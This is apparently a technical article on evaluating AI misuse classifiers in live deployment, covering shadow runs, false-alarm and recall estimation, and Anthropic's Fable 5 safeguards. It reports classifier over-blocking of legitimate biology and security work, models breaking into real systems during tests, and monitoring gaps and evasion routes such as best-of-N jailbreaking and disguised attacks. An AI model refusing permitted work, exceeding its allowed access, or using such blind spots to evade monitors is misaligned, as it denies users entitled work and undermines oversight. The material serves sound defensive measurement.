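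If an older classifier is already blocking requests, the new one can't score what would have come next in the conversations the old one ends. The log then contains less misuse than the new classifier would face if it replaced the old one.

Running a classifier silently doesn't show how users would react to being blocked, which matters most for attackers. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker keeps resubmitting a prompt with small changes until one version succeeds. A silent classifier blocks nothing, so an attacker who gets an answer on the first attempt has no reason to keep trying. The classifier may therefore catch a large share of the attacks in a shadow log and still fail against the same people once it starts blocking them.

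### Traffic that never reaches the classifier

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) disclosed that, from May 2025 to April 2026, the company's biology classifiers did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people generated around 133 million exchanges there, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging.

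The December 2025 shadow run fell within those eleven months. Its flag rates could not have revealed the gap, because traffic that bypasses the classifiers is missing from both the flags and the total. Comparing the total with an independent count of exchanges would have revealed the gap if that count included the contractor platforms. But Anthropic had not considered those platforms as a source of risk in its previous risk report, so a count based on the same assumptions might have left them out too.

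After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 screen every message people had sent on the platforms. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate red teaming. Staff read the other 62 and 30 randomly selected red-teaming transcripts. None showed clearly concerning misuse, but a few might have had both harmful and legitimate uses.

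This is reassuring about misuse that Sonnet 5 could recognise, but staff read only 92 of the flagged transcripts, and the screening could not reveal misuse that the model failed to flag. Anthropic concluded that other such gaps had become more likely. The same report describes a second gap, in which a few contractors obtained an access key that let them use Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, for about two weeks with no blocking biology classifiers in place.

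Some customers, many of them in regulated industries, have zero data retention agreements, under which the AI company does not store their prompts or the model's answers. The company can still run a classifier on each request as it arrives, but if it then discards the data, nobody can later label the flags as correct or incorrect, or look for misuse spread over many requests.

From 9 June 2026, Anthropic required such customers to accept 30 days of data retention to use its most capable models. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* acknowledges that many found this difficult. The company later let eligible customers use some of those models without retention while it built an alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Under this system, the data can stay in cloud storage that the customer controls, where Anthropic's automated systems analyse a moving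 window of traffic and send any flags to the customer.

The new system entered public beta in November 2026. Its alerts contain no prompts or responses, and no employee of Anthropic or the cloud provider can read the conversations, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). OpenAI is developing a similar system, in which it would receive a narrow safety signal without seeing the content, according to *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (Axios, 2026).

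These systems should help to catch misuse that unfolds over many requests, but they leave the developer with flags it cannot verify. For instance, Anthropic could count how often a silent classifier flagged a bank's or hospital's traffic, but could not check how many of those flags were right. Leaving these customers out of the evaluation would be worse, because their specialised work may well produce more false alarms than ordinary chat. As a compromise, the customer's own staff could label a random sample according to the developer's written policy and return only the totals. The developer should report these results separately, since it cannot check the labels.

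### Privacy and consent

A shadow run may be unacceptable even if users don't notice it. Running one more automated classifier on traffic the company already scans adds little intrusion, but having people read private conversations to label them adds much more, especially when most of those conversations are harmless.

Asking each user to consent to a silent run would defeat much of its purpose, because people planning misuse would refuse and the remaining users would all be volunteers, as WildChat's were. A more reasonable approach is to tell all users in advance that automated systems check conversations for misuse and that staff may read some of them. The developer should also say whether it will use the conversations to train later classifiers. Anthropic does not use data held under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards for this training.

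The rules on access also affect what the run can measure. Under Anthropic's 30-day retention policy, employees cannot read stored conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read one through a controlled path, for example after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access. These rules work for labelling flagged conversations, but they do not clearly allow anyone to read a random sample of unflagged ones, which the developer needs to look for misses. The company also deletes unflagged data after 30 days, so in a run as long as the December one, the first unflagged conversations would be deleted before the run ended. A developer has to arrange access and a labelling schedule before the run starts, and should include both in the plan its privacy staff approve.

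### Acting on a real danger

If a silent classifier flags someone who appears to be building a weapon, the developer cannot wait until the run ends to act. But it also cannot investigate everyone the classifier flags. In the worked example with 10 million conversations, 5,000 of the 5,090 flags were false.

The plan should therefore set a second, higher threshold for action, such as a very high score or repeated flags from one account. In its 2025 announcement, Anthropic suggested looking more closely at users who repeatedly trigger its classifiers. Someone outside the evaluation team should review the cases above this threshold daily and have the authority to restrict an account or escalate the case. If the team reads the log only at the end of the run, it may learn of an attack weeks too late.

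Intervening does little damage to the measurement. The log already contains the flag that led to the intervention, so the evaluators can keep everything up to that point, leave out the account's later traffic and report the number of interventions. Zhang and Jiang do not mention any such arrangement. Most of the 157 calls they counted as real detections involved an agent reading information and sending it to someone its owner had not approved, and they do not say whether anyone warned the owners at the time.

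When the data stays with the customer, the customer also takes on most of the duty to act. Its security team is well placed to deal with stolen credentials or a rogue employee. The arrangement offers much less protection against misuse by the customer organisation itself, because that organisation receives the alerts. Before starting a silent run on such traffic, the developer and the customer should agree on which alerts the developer will also receive and what it may do about them.

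## Measuring false alarms

A flag rate, such as the 0.05% from Anthropic's December run, only puts an upper limit on the false-positive rate. To estimate the false-positive rate itself, people have to read a sample of the flagged conversations and judge each against the written policy.

### Labelling a sample of flags

Suppose a classifier flags 5,000 of 10 million conversations, and the developer draws 400 of those flags at random. Two reviewers label each conversation separately. They shouldn't see the classifier's scores, because a high score would make them more likely to call a borderline request harmful. The developer should also mix in unflagged conversations, so that reviewers can't assume the classifier flagged everything they see. These should be on the same subjects as the flagged ones, because reviewers could easily guess that a conversation about recipes or homework hadn't been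 flagged.

For the 400 flagged conversations, the reviewers' labels might look like this:

| | Second reviewer: harmful | Second reviewer: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer: harmful | 40 | 15 |
| First reviewer: harmless | 15 | 330 |

The two reviewers agreed on 370 of 400 conversations, or 92.5%, but much of that agreement could be due to chance. Each reviewer called 345 conversations harmless, and two people who assigned that many harmless labels at random would agree about 76% of the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, divides the reviewers' improvement over chance by the largest improvement possible. Here it is (92.5 − 76.3) / (100 − 76.3), or 0.68. Of the 70 conversations that at least one reviewer called harmful, they agreed on only 40. The developer should read the other 30, because they may show that the policy is unclear about some kind of request.

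A third reviewer then settles the disputes, calling 10 harmless and 20 harmful. That makes 340 false flags out of 400, or 85%, with a 95% confidence interval from 81% to 88%. Multiplying by the flag rate of 0.05% gives a false-positive rate of about 0.043%, with an interval from 0.041% to 0.044%. The review barely changes the estimated false-positive rate, but the developer now knows that precision is between 12% and 19%, so roughly 590 to 940 of the 5,000 flags caught real misuse.

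The confidence interval accounts only for sampling error. The share of false flags would have been 90% if the third reviewer had called all 30 disputed conversations harmless, and 82.5% if the reviewer had called them all harmful. That range is as wide as the confidence interval, and reading more flags would not narrow it.

Accounts flagged repeatedly, whether rightly or wrongly, make the interval too narrow. If the 400 flags came from 100 accounts with four flags each, and every flag on an account deserved the same label, the sample would hold only as much information as 100 independent flags, and the interval would run from 77% to 91%. The developer can avoid this by sampling accounts first and then conversations, or can allow for it by resampling whole accounts when calculating the interval.

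### From requests to users

A rate that sounds tiny per request can affect a lot of people. If the classifier wrongly flags a share *p* of harmless requests, the share of users who get at least one false flag in *n* requests is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

With *p* at 0.05%, the same classifier produces all of these figures:

| Unit | Harmless requests in it | Share with at least one false flag |
|---|---|---|
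| Request | 1 | 0.05% |
| Conversation | 10 | 0.5% |
| Long working session | 50 | 2.5% |
| User, over a month | 300 | 14% |
| Organisation of 50 users, over a month | 15,000 | 99.9% |

The formula assumes that every request has the same chance of a false flag, regardless of who sends it or whether that person's other requests were flagged, but real false flags cluster. Suppose biologists make up 2% of users, send 2% of the requests and receive all the false flags. The classifier would then wrongly flag 2.5% of their requests. Biologists would get an average of 7.5 false flags each in the month, and almost all of them would get at least one. The share of users affected would fall from 14% to 2%, although the rate per request would still be 0.05%.

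Without any assumption about independence, the share of users affected can't exceed 300 × 0.05%, or 15%, but it could be far lower. A developer who has account identifiers should skip the formula and count affected users directly, along with how many received five or more false flags. Outsiders usually have only a published rate, so they have to convert it to a share of users and state the assumption.

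### Flags that follow the policy and still block legitimate users

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Anthropic deliberately sets its classifiers to trigger on some requests it knows are probably benign, so a request has to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic calls these blocked but probably harmless requests the "safety margin". The margin allows for the classifier's imprecision, since a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is may still fall inside it. It also gives some protection against jailbreaks, because an attacker who gets only slightly past the classifier may unlock only harmless material.

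After Fable 5 launched, Anthropic published the categories that its cybersecurity classifiers were meant to distinguish. The last column shows how these categories apply to labelling flags.

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment on Fable 5 | Is a block a false positive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware, malware | Block | No |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, developing exploits | Block | No, even if the user is a professional with permission |
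| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allow many, but block a "large fraction" as a margin | Depends on the definition |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, log analysis | Allow | Yes |

Anthropic has used more than one definition of a false positive. *Redeploying Fable 5* counts blocks inside the margin as false positives, whereas Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 counts only blocks of uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A company using the second, narrower definition can stop counting a block as a false positive by rewriting its policy to cover the blocked use.

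Reviewers should therefore record both whether the policy calls for a block and whether the user seems to have a legitimate purpose. Suppose that 200 of the 340 harmless flags in the worked example fall inside a deliberate margin, where the policy calls for a block. The classifier has then misapplied the policy in 140 of 400 flags (35%) and obstructed a legitimate user in 340 (85%). Engineers need the first figure to improve the classifier, and anyone evaluating the policy needs the second to judge whether its benefits justify obstructing those users.

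### Claude Fable 5 at launch

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a much wider margin in its safeguards than any earlier model. In the launch post, Anthropic said its priority was to release the model safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards were too broad. Most biology and chemistry requests would therefore fall back to Claude Opus 4.8, it said. It later added that Fable 5 could significantly help someone develop a biological weapon, and that waiting for a more precise classifier would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

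This was probably a good trade for most users. A programmer who never asks about biology got the new model sooner, and someone with an occasional health question got an answer from a slightly weaker model. Biologists benefited much less. The argument also supports having some margin but doesn't show how wide it should be. That depends on how many more harmful requests the classifier catches each time the margin widens, which Anthropic's explanations of the margin don't include.

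The launch post reported that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions involved no fallback. Anthropic published this on the day of release, so the data presumably came from testing and early-access customers. A practitioner quoted by SecurityBrief took it to mean "a roughly 5% false-positive rate" and reported seeing far more false alarms on legitimate security prompts. But the 5% includes correct flags, and it counts sessions rather than requests. If flags are independent, 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.1% of requests when each session contains 50 requests, and about 1% when each contains five. Someone who starts one session each working day would have roughly a 64% chance of at least one fallback in a month.

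The Executive Brief's *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits* combined the session figure with one user's report of a refusal in a session where the only input was "hello!". Anthropic had made no such admission about greetings. The user's report is still useful, because no safety margin explains a flag on "hello!", and a random sample of 400 flags could easily miss such a rare fault. User complaints help identify kinds of error, but they are a poor basis for estimating how common those errors are.

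Many of the complaints concerned basic biology, such as the question "What is protein?" that Understanding AI tried. An unsigned test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 multiple-choice questions to the model from MMLU, a public collection of exam questions. Opus 4.8 answered all of them. Fable 5's safeguards blocked 43:

| Subject | Questions blocked, out of 15 |
|---|---|
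| High-school biology | 15 |
| Virology | 11 |
| College chemistry | 9 |
| College medicine | 8 |
| Computer security | 0 |
| High-school mathematics | 0 |
| Philosophy | 0 |
| Econometrics | 0 |

The test's overall rate of 36% means little because it depends on which subjects the tester chose. The rates by subject are more informative, but each is based on only 15 questions. The classifier blocked all 15 in high-school biology, which gives a 95% interval of 78% to 100%. It blocked 11 of 15 in virology. The tester concludes that the classifier blocked high-school biology more often than virology, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10). Anthropic meant to block nearly all biology at launch, so most of these blocks followed the policy.

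The zero for computer security is misleading for a different reason. Exam questions about security evidently don't resemble security professionals' daily work, so a benchmark built from them would have missed the false alarms these professionals encountered. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads a security research team at IBM, complained that Fable 5 rejected anything even tangentially related to cybersecurity, including reading a blog post, according to SC Media. Matt Suiche, another security veteran, found that just asking for secure code triggered a flag.

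Professional testers also got very different rates depending on the mix of tasks. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 fell back on about 8% of the tasks in Artificial Analysis's general index and refused about 35% of those in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks. Another tester, Vals AI, found a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions. Vals AI scored the model once with Opus 4.8 answering the flagged questions and once with every refusal counted as a failure. The overall score fell only from 75.14% to 74.92%, which hid a drop from 93.18% to 55.56% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. The safeguards must therefore have stopped at least 37.6% of the GPQA Diamond questions.

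### The August rewrite

In August 2026 Anthropic rewrote the rules that define what the biology classifier should flag, spelling out many benign uses, and retrained the classifier on new data. It reported that biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its testing. A footnote gave the fall in fallbacks of every kind, which varied enormously between products. If biology fallbacks fell by 85% on each product and nothing else changed, dividing the total fall by 0.85 gives biology's share of the earlier fallbacks:

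| Product | Fall in all fallbacks | Implied share of earlier fallbacks due to biology |
|---|---|---|
| Claude.ai, the chat product | 67% | 79% |
| Cowork, for office tasks | 55% | 65% |
| Claude Code, for programming | 17% | 20% |
| Claude Platform, for developers | 7% | 8% |

Someone who asked Claude.ai health questions would have noticed a large change, but a typical developer on the Claude Platform might not have noticed any. All five percentages can be accurate, but a reader who saw only the 85% figure would greatly overestimate the change on most products.

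The 85% fall in biology fallbacks is also an average over users who benefited by different amounts. The update mainly helped with everyday questions, such as interpreting lab results or learning about biology at school, and with clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back to Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. If everyday questions had made up 90% of biology fallbacks and researchers' requests the other 10%, a 94% fall in the first group and no fall in the second would have produced the same 85% overall.

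In September, Anthropic described the result as an 85% drop in flags on benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. This is narrower than an 85% drop in biology fallbacks, which include correct flags on dangerous requests. The two claims would be nearly the same only if elementary questions had caused almost all the fallbacks.

A developer could measure false alarms among biologists more directly. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life scientists access to models with looser biology safeguards. Running the public classifier silently on those scientists' traffic would show how often it flags people whose credentials the company has already checked. These scientists may do more sensitive work than the average biologist, so the result would describe verified researchers, not biologists in general.

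Counting fallbacks also gives equal weight to very different experiences. Users had reported sessions that stopped in the middle of a task (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*), and losing an afternoon's work is worse than getting a slightly weaker answer about a blood test. Some people stop using the model altogether. Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between AI models, said that users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions (Axios, 2026, *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*). If frustrated biologists leave, the number of fallbacks on live traffic falls even though the classifier hasn't improved. Running the old and new versions of the classifier on the same conversations avoids this problem.

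### The September claim about cybersecurity

Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with a revised cybersecurity classifier. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* states that the new safeguards block "60% fewer false positives" and, elsewhere, that Claude Code users can expect about 60% fewer interventions per session on average. These are different claims, because the second figure may also count correct interventions.

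Part of the fall in interventions came from a change of policy. Anthropic had previously meant to block the most powerful kind of vulnerability finding, but it now allowed the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. The change makes the product more useful to defenders, but it doesn't show that the classifier has become better at telling attackers from defenders. Suppose that interventions fell from 100 to 40, and that 30 of the original 100 concerned work that the new policy allows. If all 30 disappeared, the other 70 fell to 40, a reduction of 43%. If the newly allowed work had instead accounted for 50 of the original 100, the rest would have fallen by only 20%.

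The size of the 60% reduction also depends on the baseline. After a reported jailbreak and the temporary withdrawal of Fable 5 in June, Anthropic retrained the cybersecurity classifier, which made it flag more routine coding and debugging. *Made with Fable 5.1* compares the new version with "the previous safeguards on Fable 5". If that means the stricter June version, some of the reduction only reversed the earlier increase.

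The *System Card* contains better evidence of a real improvement. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related traffic from two older models and used a language model to pick out purely defensive sessions, such as fixing known flaws or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's classifier blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, though still more than Opus 5's. The policy had always allowed this kind of work, so the new permission to search for vulnerabilities cannot explain the difference. However, the language model may misjudge the same requests that the classifier does. Having people label a few hundred of the sessions would show how reliable its labels are.

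### Whether the classifiers still caught harmful requests

A higher threshold would also reduce false alarms, even on traffic that the policy has always allowed, so fewer flags are evidence of better discrimination only if recall has not fallen.

Anthropic published some evidence that recall had held up for cybersecurity. The *System Card* reports that Fable 5.1's classifiers "fully saturate" a test of harmful requests, meaning they caught essentially all of them. Fable 5.1 was also about as hard for an automated attacker to break as Fable 5. These results make a large loss of recall unlikely for the kinds of request tested. But a test that a classifier passes perfectly is poor at detecting a small loss. If such a test contained 300 requests and the classifier caught them all, its true miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 1%, and its miss rate on better-disguised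 ones could be much higher.

There is less published evidence for biology, even though Anthropic said it blocked so much because biological misuse could be catastrophic. In its August announcement, the company said it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but it gave no recall figure for either version. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the change behind the 85% fall also let some dangerous requests through. Anthropic could settle much of this by running both versions on the same set of harmful biology requests and publishing how many the old one caught but the new one missed.

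## Estimating how much misuse is missed

Running two classifiers on the same harmful requests shows which one catches more, but not how much real misuse either one misses. To learn that, a developer has to find harmful conversations among those the classifier passed. Hardly anyone reads these, because there are millions of them and nearly all are harmless. This makes recall, the share of misuse a classifier catches, the hardest basic rate to measure in live use.

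Medical researchers have the same difficulty with screening. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy to men whose blood test for prostate cancer is above a cut-off but not to men below it, so they learn little about the cancers the test misses. If researchers calculate recall from the biopsied men alone, it will be too high. This error is called verification bias. *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites a review that found it in 54% of 112 studies in major journals.

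A developer who calculates recall from labeled flagged conversations, plus a few others that happened to come to light, will introduce the same bias. One way to avoid it is to report only precision. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026), a study of detectors for psychologically risky chatbot replies, checked only flagged replies in its outside datasets, so it could estimate precision but not recall. On one dataset, precision was 65.6% for the simplest detector and 96.6% for a cascade of detectors. Those figures don't show which missed less, because a detector can reach high precision by flagging only blatant cases.

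### Correcting for unread conversations

Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an example in which 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan looks abnormal in 100 of them, and 75 of those have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 50. Of the 400 with normal scans, 40 have a biopsy, which finds cancer in 5. Among people who have biopsies, the scan detects 50 of 55 cancers, a recall of 91%.

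The standard correction, by Begg and Greenes, scales each group up to its full size. If 50 of 75 biopsies after an abnormal scan found cancer, all 100 would have found about 67. If 5 of 40 after a normal scan found it, all 400 would have found 50. The corrected recall is 67 out of 117, or 57%. For a classifier, let *F* and *U* be the numbers of flagged and unflagged conversations, and let *f* and *u* be the shares of the reviewed conversations in each group that are harmful. Then

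recall = *F* × *f* / (*F* × *f* + *U* × *u*).

The formula assumes that the reviewed conversations in each group are typical of that group. The choice of what to review may depend on the classifier's decision, but within each group it must not depend on whether a conversation is harmful. If reviewers read only the unflagged conversations that other users or the police have complained about, *u* will be far too high.

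*Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* (Day, Eldred-Evans and colleagues, 2022) uses a prostate cancer study to show that a correction for missing reference tests can depend on one person's result. Each of 403 men had three screening tests, and 221 were negative on all three. Only one of the 221 had a biopsy, which he was given because separate software had marked something on his scan. The correction assumes the other 220 resembled him, so if his biopsy had found significant cancer, the formula would have assigned cancer to all of them. Day and colleagues recommend giving the reference test to a random share of people who screen negative.

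Random selection removes the bias, but the estimate still depends on a handful of discoveries. In the scan example, the corrected recall would be 77% if the 40 biopsies after normal scans had found two cancers, 87% if they had found one and 100% if they had found none. Cronin and Vickers also cite a published study of a cervical cancer test that reported a corrected recall of 100%. One missed case would have lowered it to 70%.

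### What 10,000 random reviews can show

The classifier in the worked example handled 10 million conversations, caught 90 harmful ones and missed 10. Its recall is 90%, but the developer knows only about the 90 it caught. If reviewers read 10,000 unflagged conversations chosen at random, the sample has about a 1% chance of containing any of the 10 misses.

A random sample of unflagged conversations that contains no harmful ones still puts an upper limit on the likely number of misses. If a share *p* of unflagged conversations were harmful, the chance of finding none in *n* random reviews would be (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 10,000 reviews, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10,000, or about 3,000 missed conversations in 10 million. If the classifier caught 90 harmful conversations, its recall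 could then be as low as 90 out of 3,090, or about 3%.

The Begg–Greenes formula would estimate recall at 100% from the same sample. If the reviewers found one harmful conversation, it would count as about 1,000 misses and the estimate would fall to 8%. No possible result from this sample would give an estimate near the true 90%.

To bound the misses at 10, reviewers would have to read about 3 million unflagged conversations and find no misuse. At a minute each, that would take nearly 30 people a year. They would probably find some, because a sample that large would contain about three of the 10 misses on average and would have only a 3% chance of containing none. If they found three, the 95% interval for recall would run from about 78% to 97%, which is useful but would take an unreasonable amount of reviewing. Williams and colleagues, who forecast model behaviour from random samples of conversations,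 likewise say that developers still need traditional tests to catch the rarest failures.

Random sampling works much better on social media, where violations are more common. Meta and YouTube sample individual views of posts and videos, and reviewers label the content. The companies publish the share of views that were of violating content, which Meta calls prevalence and YouTube calls the violative view rate. Counting views gives widely seen posts more weight. Facebook estimated that 10 or 11 of every 10,000 views in the third quarter of 2020 were of hate speech, and YouTube estimated that 16 to 18 of every 10,000 views in the following quarter were of violating videos of any kind. A sample of 10,000 views would therefore contain an average of at least 10 violations, compared with 0.1 in 10,000 conversations in the worked example. For some of its rarest violations, Meta publishes only an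 upper limit on prevalence.

These figures count what people saw despite the platform's enforcement, so they measure misses directly. Facebook also publishes a proactive rate, the share of the content it acted on that it found before any user reported it. This rate excludes posts that neither the company nor its users caught, so it does not measure recall. The proactive rate for hate speech was about 95% in late 2020, but internal documents disclosed by Frances Haugen, a former employee, included an estimate that the company might be acting on as little as 3% to 5% of hate speech.

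An AI developer could copy the platforms' method for broad categories of misuse, such as spam or harassment. For weapons-related misuse, it would usually have to publish an upper limit on how much it misses and look for missed cases in other ways.

### Reviewing the likeliest misses

Reviewers can find more misses in the same time if they read extra conversations from just below the threshold, as in the sampling plan for a shadow run. With stratified sampling, which divides the unflagged conversations into bands by score, the estimate is

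missed = Σ *N* × *h* / *n*,

where *N* is the number of conversations in a band, *n* is the number reviewed and *h* is the number found to be harmful. Importance sampling works without bands. Each conversation has its own chance of review, which rises with its score, and each harmful one that reviewers find counts as 1 divided by that chance. Either method gives an unbiased estimate if every conversation had a known chance of review above zero. But they save effort only if missed misuse tends to score higher than harmless traffic.

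In the worked example, perhaps 8 of the 10 misses are among the 20,000 conversations just below the threshold. Reviewing half of that band would find about four of them and give an estimate close to eight. The other two misses are among nearly 10 million conversations with low scores. Another 10,000 reviews there would almost certainly find neither, and the upper bound on misses there would still be about 3,000. The developer would have learned a lot about misses near the threshold but almost nothing about attacks that the classifier scored as harmless. Those attacks may matter most, because someone who has found a way to disguise an attack can keep using it.

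A developer can reduce this problem by sorting conversations with a score from a different system. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, trained probes to read a safety classifier's internal activations and estimate the chance that its decision was wrong under the developer's policy. Across three classifiers and two public datasets, the probes recovered 29% to 81% of the unsafe items the classifiers had passed. Reviewers could start with the conversations that such a probe rates as the most likely misses.

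Sandoval and Topcu also suggest averaging the probe's estimates over all passed traffic to estimate the miss rate without labels. This requires the probe's probabilities to be accurate on current traffic. In their tests, the average calibration error, the gap between predicted and actual error rates, was 1.1 to 1.4 percentage points. That is good enough for datasets with plenty of unsafe content, but an error of one point on 10 million conversations could mean counting 100,000 misses that did not happen. When misuse is rare, the probe is much more useful for choosing which conversations to review than for estimating how many were missed.

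### Second screens and overlapping detectors

A developer can also run a second, broader detector over the traffic that the first one passed and have people review what it flags. If the classifier caught *C* harmful conversations and the second screen leads reviewers to *E* extra ones, then

recall ≤ *C* / (*C* + *E*).

The upper limit on recall equals the true recall only if the second screen and the reviewers find every case the classifier missed. If the classifier caught 90 cases and the second screen found 9 more, recall is at most 90/99, or about 91%. If the second screen finds nothing, the upper limit is 100%, which is uninformative.

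Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of this kind, though it looked for models breaking into real systems during tests rather than misuse by users. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents. Staff noticed only while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator, that the search had missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access. That set contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for simple signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

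The new search found all four known incidents again, which was a useful check. But four is a small sample, and a search that catches only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. The first search had also failed because the transcripts weren't among those searched, which no improvement in the detector could have fixed.

Capture–recapture goes further and uses the overlap between two detectors to estimate what both missed. Biologists use it to count fish. They catch some, mark them, release them and see how many fish in a second catch have marks. For detectors, let *A* and *B* be the numbers of confirmed harmful conversations that the classifier and the second detector each find, and let *M* be the number that both find. Then

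total harmful = *A* × *B* / *M*, and the classifier's recall = *M* / *B*.

If the classifier finds 90 harmful conversations, the second detector finds 80, and 72 are found by both, the estimated total is 100 and the classifier's estimated recall is 90%. This assumes that the classifier is equally likely to catch a harmful conversation whether or not the second detector catches it. Two language models trained on similar data could easily break that assumption. If another 100 harmful conversations used a disguise that neither detector recognised, these three counts would be the same, but the classifier's true recall would be 45%.

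Detectors that look for different things make the estimated total too high. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (2026) used a word list and a moderation classifier to find abusive or manipulative messages among roughly 1.5 million that users had sent to chatbots. The word list flagged 31,755 messages and the classifier's harassment categories flagged 16,484, but only 3,240 were on both lists. Multiplying the first two counts and dividing by the third gives an estimated total of about 162,000. Most of the flags were wrong, though, and correcting for the precision measured in the study lowers the estimate to about 24,000. Even that is probably too high, because the word list picks up jailbreak attempts that contain nothing toxic and that the moderation classifier cannot detect, so the two overlap less than independent detectors would. The low overlap also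 makes each detector's recall look worse than it is.

The study estimates that 0.90% of messages were mistreatment, after correcting the raw flag rate of 3.00% for precision. This is a sensible correction for false alarms, but it doesn't account for mistreatment that both detectors missed, so the true rate is probably higher.

### Working back from the flag rate

The equation that gives the flag rate from recall, the false-positive rate and prevalence also works in reverse. Solving it for prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

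prevalence = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / (recall − false-positive rate).

To use the formula, the developer must already know the recall and false-positive rate for the traffic in question. The developer therefore can't use it to estimate recall without a separate estimate of prevalence.

It also breaks down when misuse is rare, because the numerator is then a tiny difference between two nearly equal numbers. With a flag rate of 0.0509% and a recall of 90%, small errors in the false-positive rate have these effects:

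| Assumed false-positive rate | Estimated harmful conversations in 10 million |
|---|---|
| 0.049% | 211 |
| 0.050% (correct) | 100 |
| 0.051% | −11 |

Reviewing 400 flags, as in the earlier example, doesn't estimate the false-positive rate precisely enough to choose between these rows. The developer would do better to count the flags that reviewers confirm and divide by the classifier's assumed recall. Ninety confirmed flags imply 100 harmful conversations if recall is 90%, and 200 if it is 45%. The estimate is only as accurate as the assumed recall, and recall measured on a benchmark will often be too high because of spectrum bias.

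### Planted cases and known incidents

A more direct approach is to send known harmful requests through the live product from test accounts and count how many the classifier flags. If it flags 270 of 300, its recall on those requests is 90%, with a 95% interval from 86% to 93%. This result applies to real misuse only if the test requests resemble it. Staff can disguise requests only in ways they know about, and a new test account lacks the history that a real offender's account might have. The developer also has to mark the test requests so it can exclude them from the traffic statistics.

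Planted cases can improve the other methods too. Reviewers who read thousands of harmless conversations will start to miss harmful ones, so the developer should hide some known harmful examples in their queue. If they spot 40 of 50, the developer can divide the number of real classifier misses they found by 0.8 to account for the ones they overlooked. The same adjustment works for a second screen, provided the planted cases are ones the first classifier missed. Otherwise the test would measure how well the second screen handles easy cases.

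Real incidents avoid the problem of artificial examples. Once the developer has confirmed that an account was misusing the product, it can use the logs to calculate the share of that account's harmful conversations that the classifier flagged. The estimate is fair only if the classifier did not help uncover the case. Most banned accounts don't meet this condition, since a flag often led to the ban. Cases first reported by a victim, the police or another company are much better evidence. For the rest, the developer can at least leave out the conversation that triggered the investigation, though an account that the classifier flagged once is probably easier to catch than one it never flagged.

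Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including cyberattacks, scams and attempts at biological misuse. Anthropic warns that these are its most notable and novel cases, not typical ones, so the share of them that a classifier caught would not be its recall on ordinary misuse. Anthropic also used what it learned from the cases to strengthen its safeguards, and an incident that helped to improve a classifier is no longer an independent test of it. Only one of the cases involved a Fable or Mythos model. The safeguards on those models may be working well, attackers may have preferred cheaper models, or nobody may have noticed the misuse yet, and a list of known cases can't distinguish between these explanations.

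### Errors in the reference labels

All of these methods rely on reviewers recognising harm. When misuse is rare, even a very good reviewer's occasional mistakes can ruin the estimate. If reviewers wrongly call one harmless conversation in 1,000 harmful, they will report about 10 false misses in a random sample of 10,000. Scaled up to 10 million conversations, that is about 10,000 misses, and the classifier's recall appears to be below 1%. Two more experts should independently check every supposed miss before anyone scales up the count, which takes little work because there are only a few to check.

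Reviewers' failure to recognise real harm is harder to fix. Suppose a classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful conversations and misses 10. If reviewers overlook half of each group, they will count 45 catches and 5 misses and still estimate recall at 90%. But a disguise that gets past the classifier may well get past a reviewer too. If reviewers recognise all 90 catches but only 2 of the 10 misses, they will estimate recall at 98%.

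Developers often use a language model as the judge because people can't read enough conversations. In Sandoval and Topcu's experiments, the judge agreed with human labels on about 92% of one dataset and 93% of the other, with kappa values of 0.84 and 0.77. If misuse occurs once in 100,000 conversations, disagreement on the other 7% or 8% would far outnumber the real cases and make any estimate unreliable. The judge may also make the same mistakes as the classifier, and comparing the two would not reveal those mistakes.

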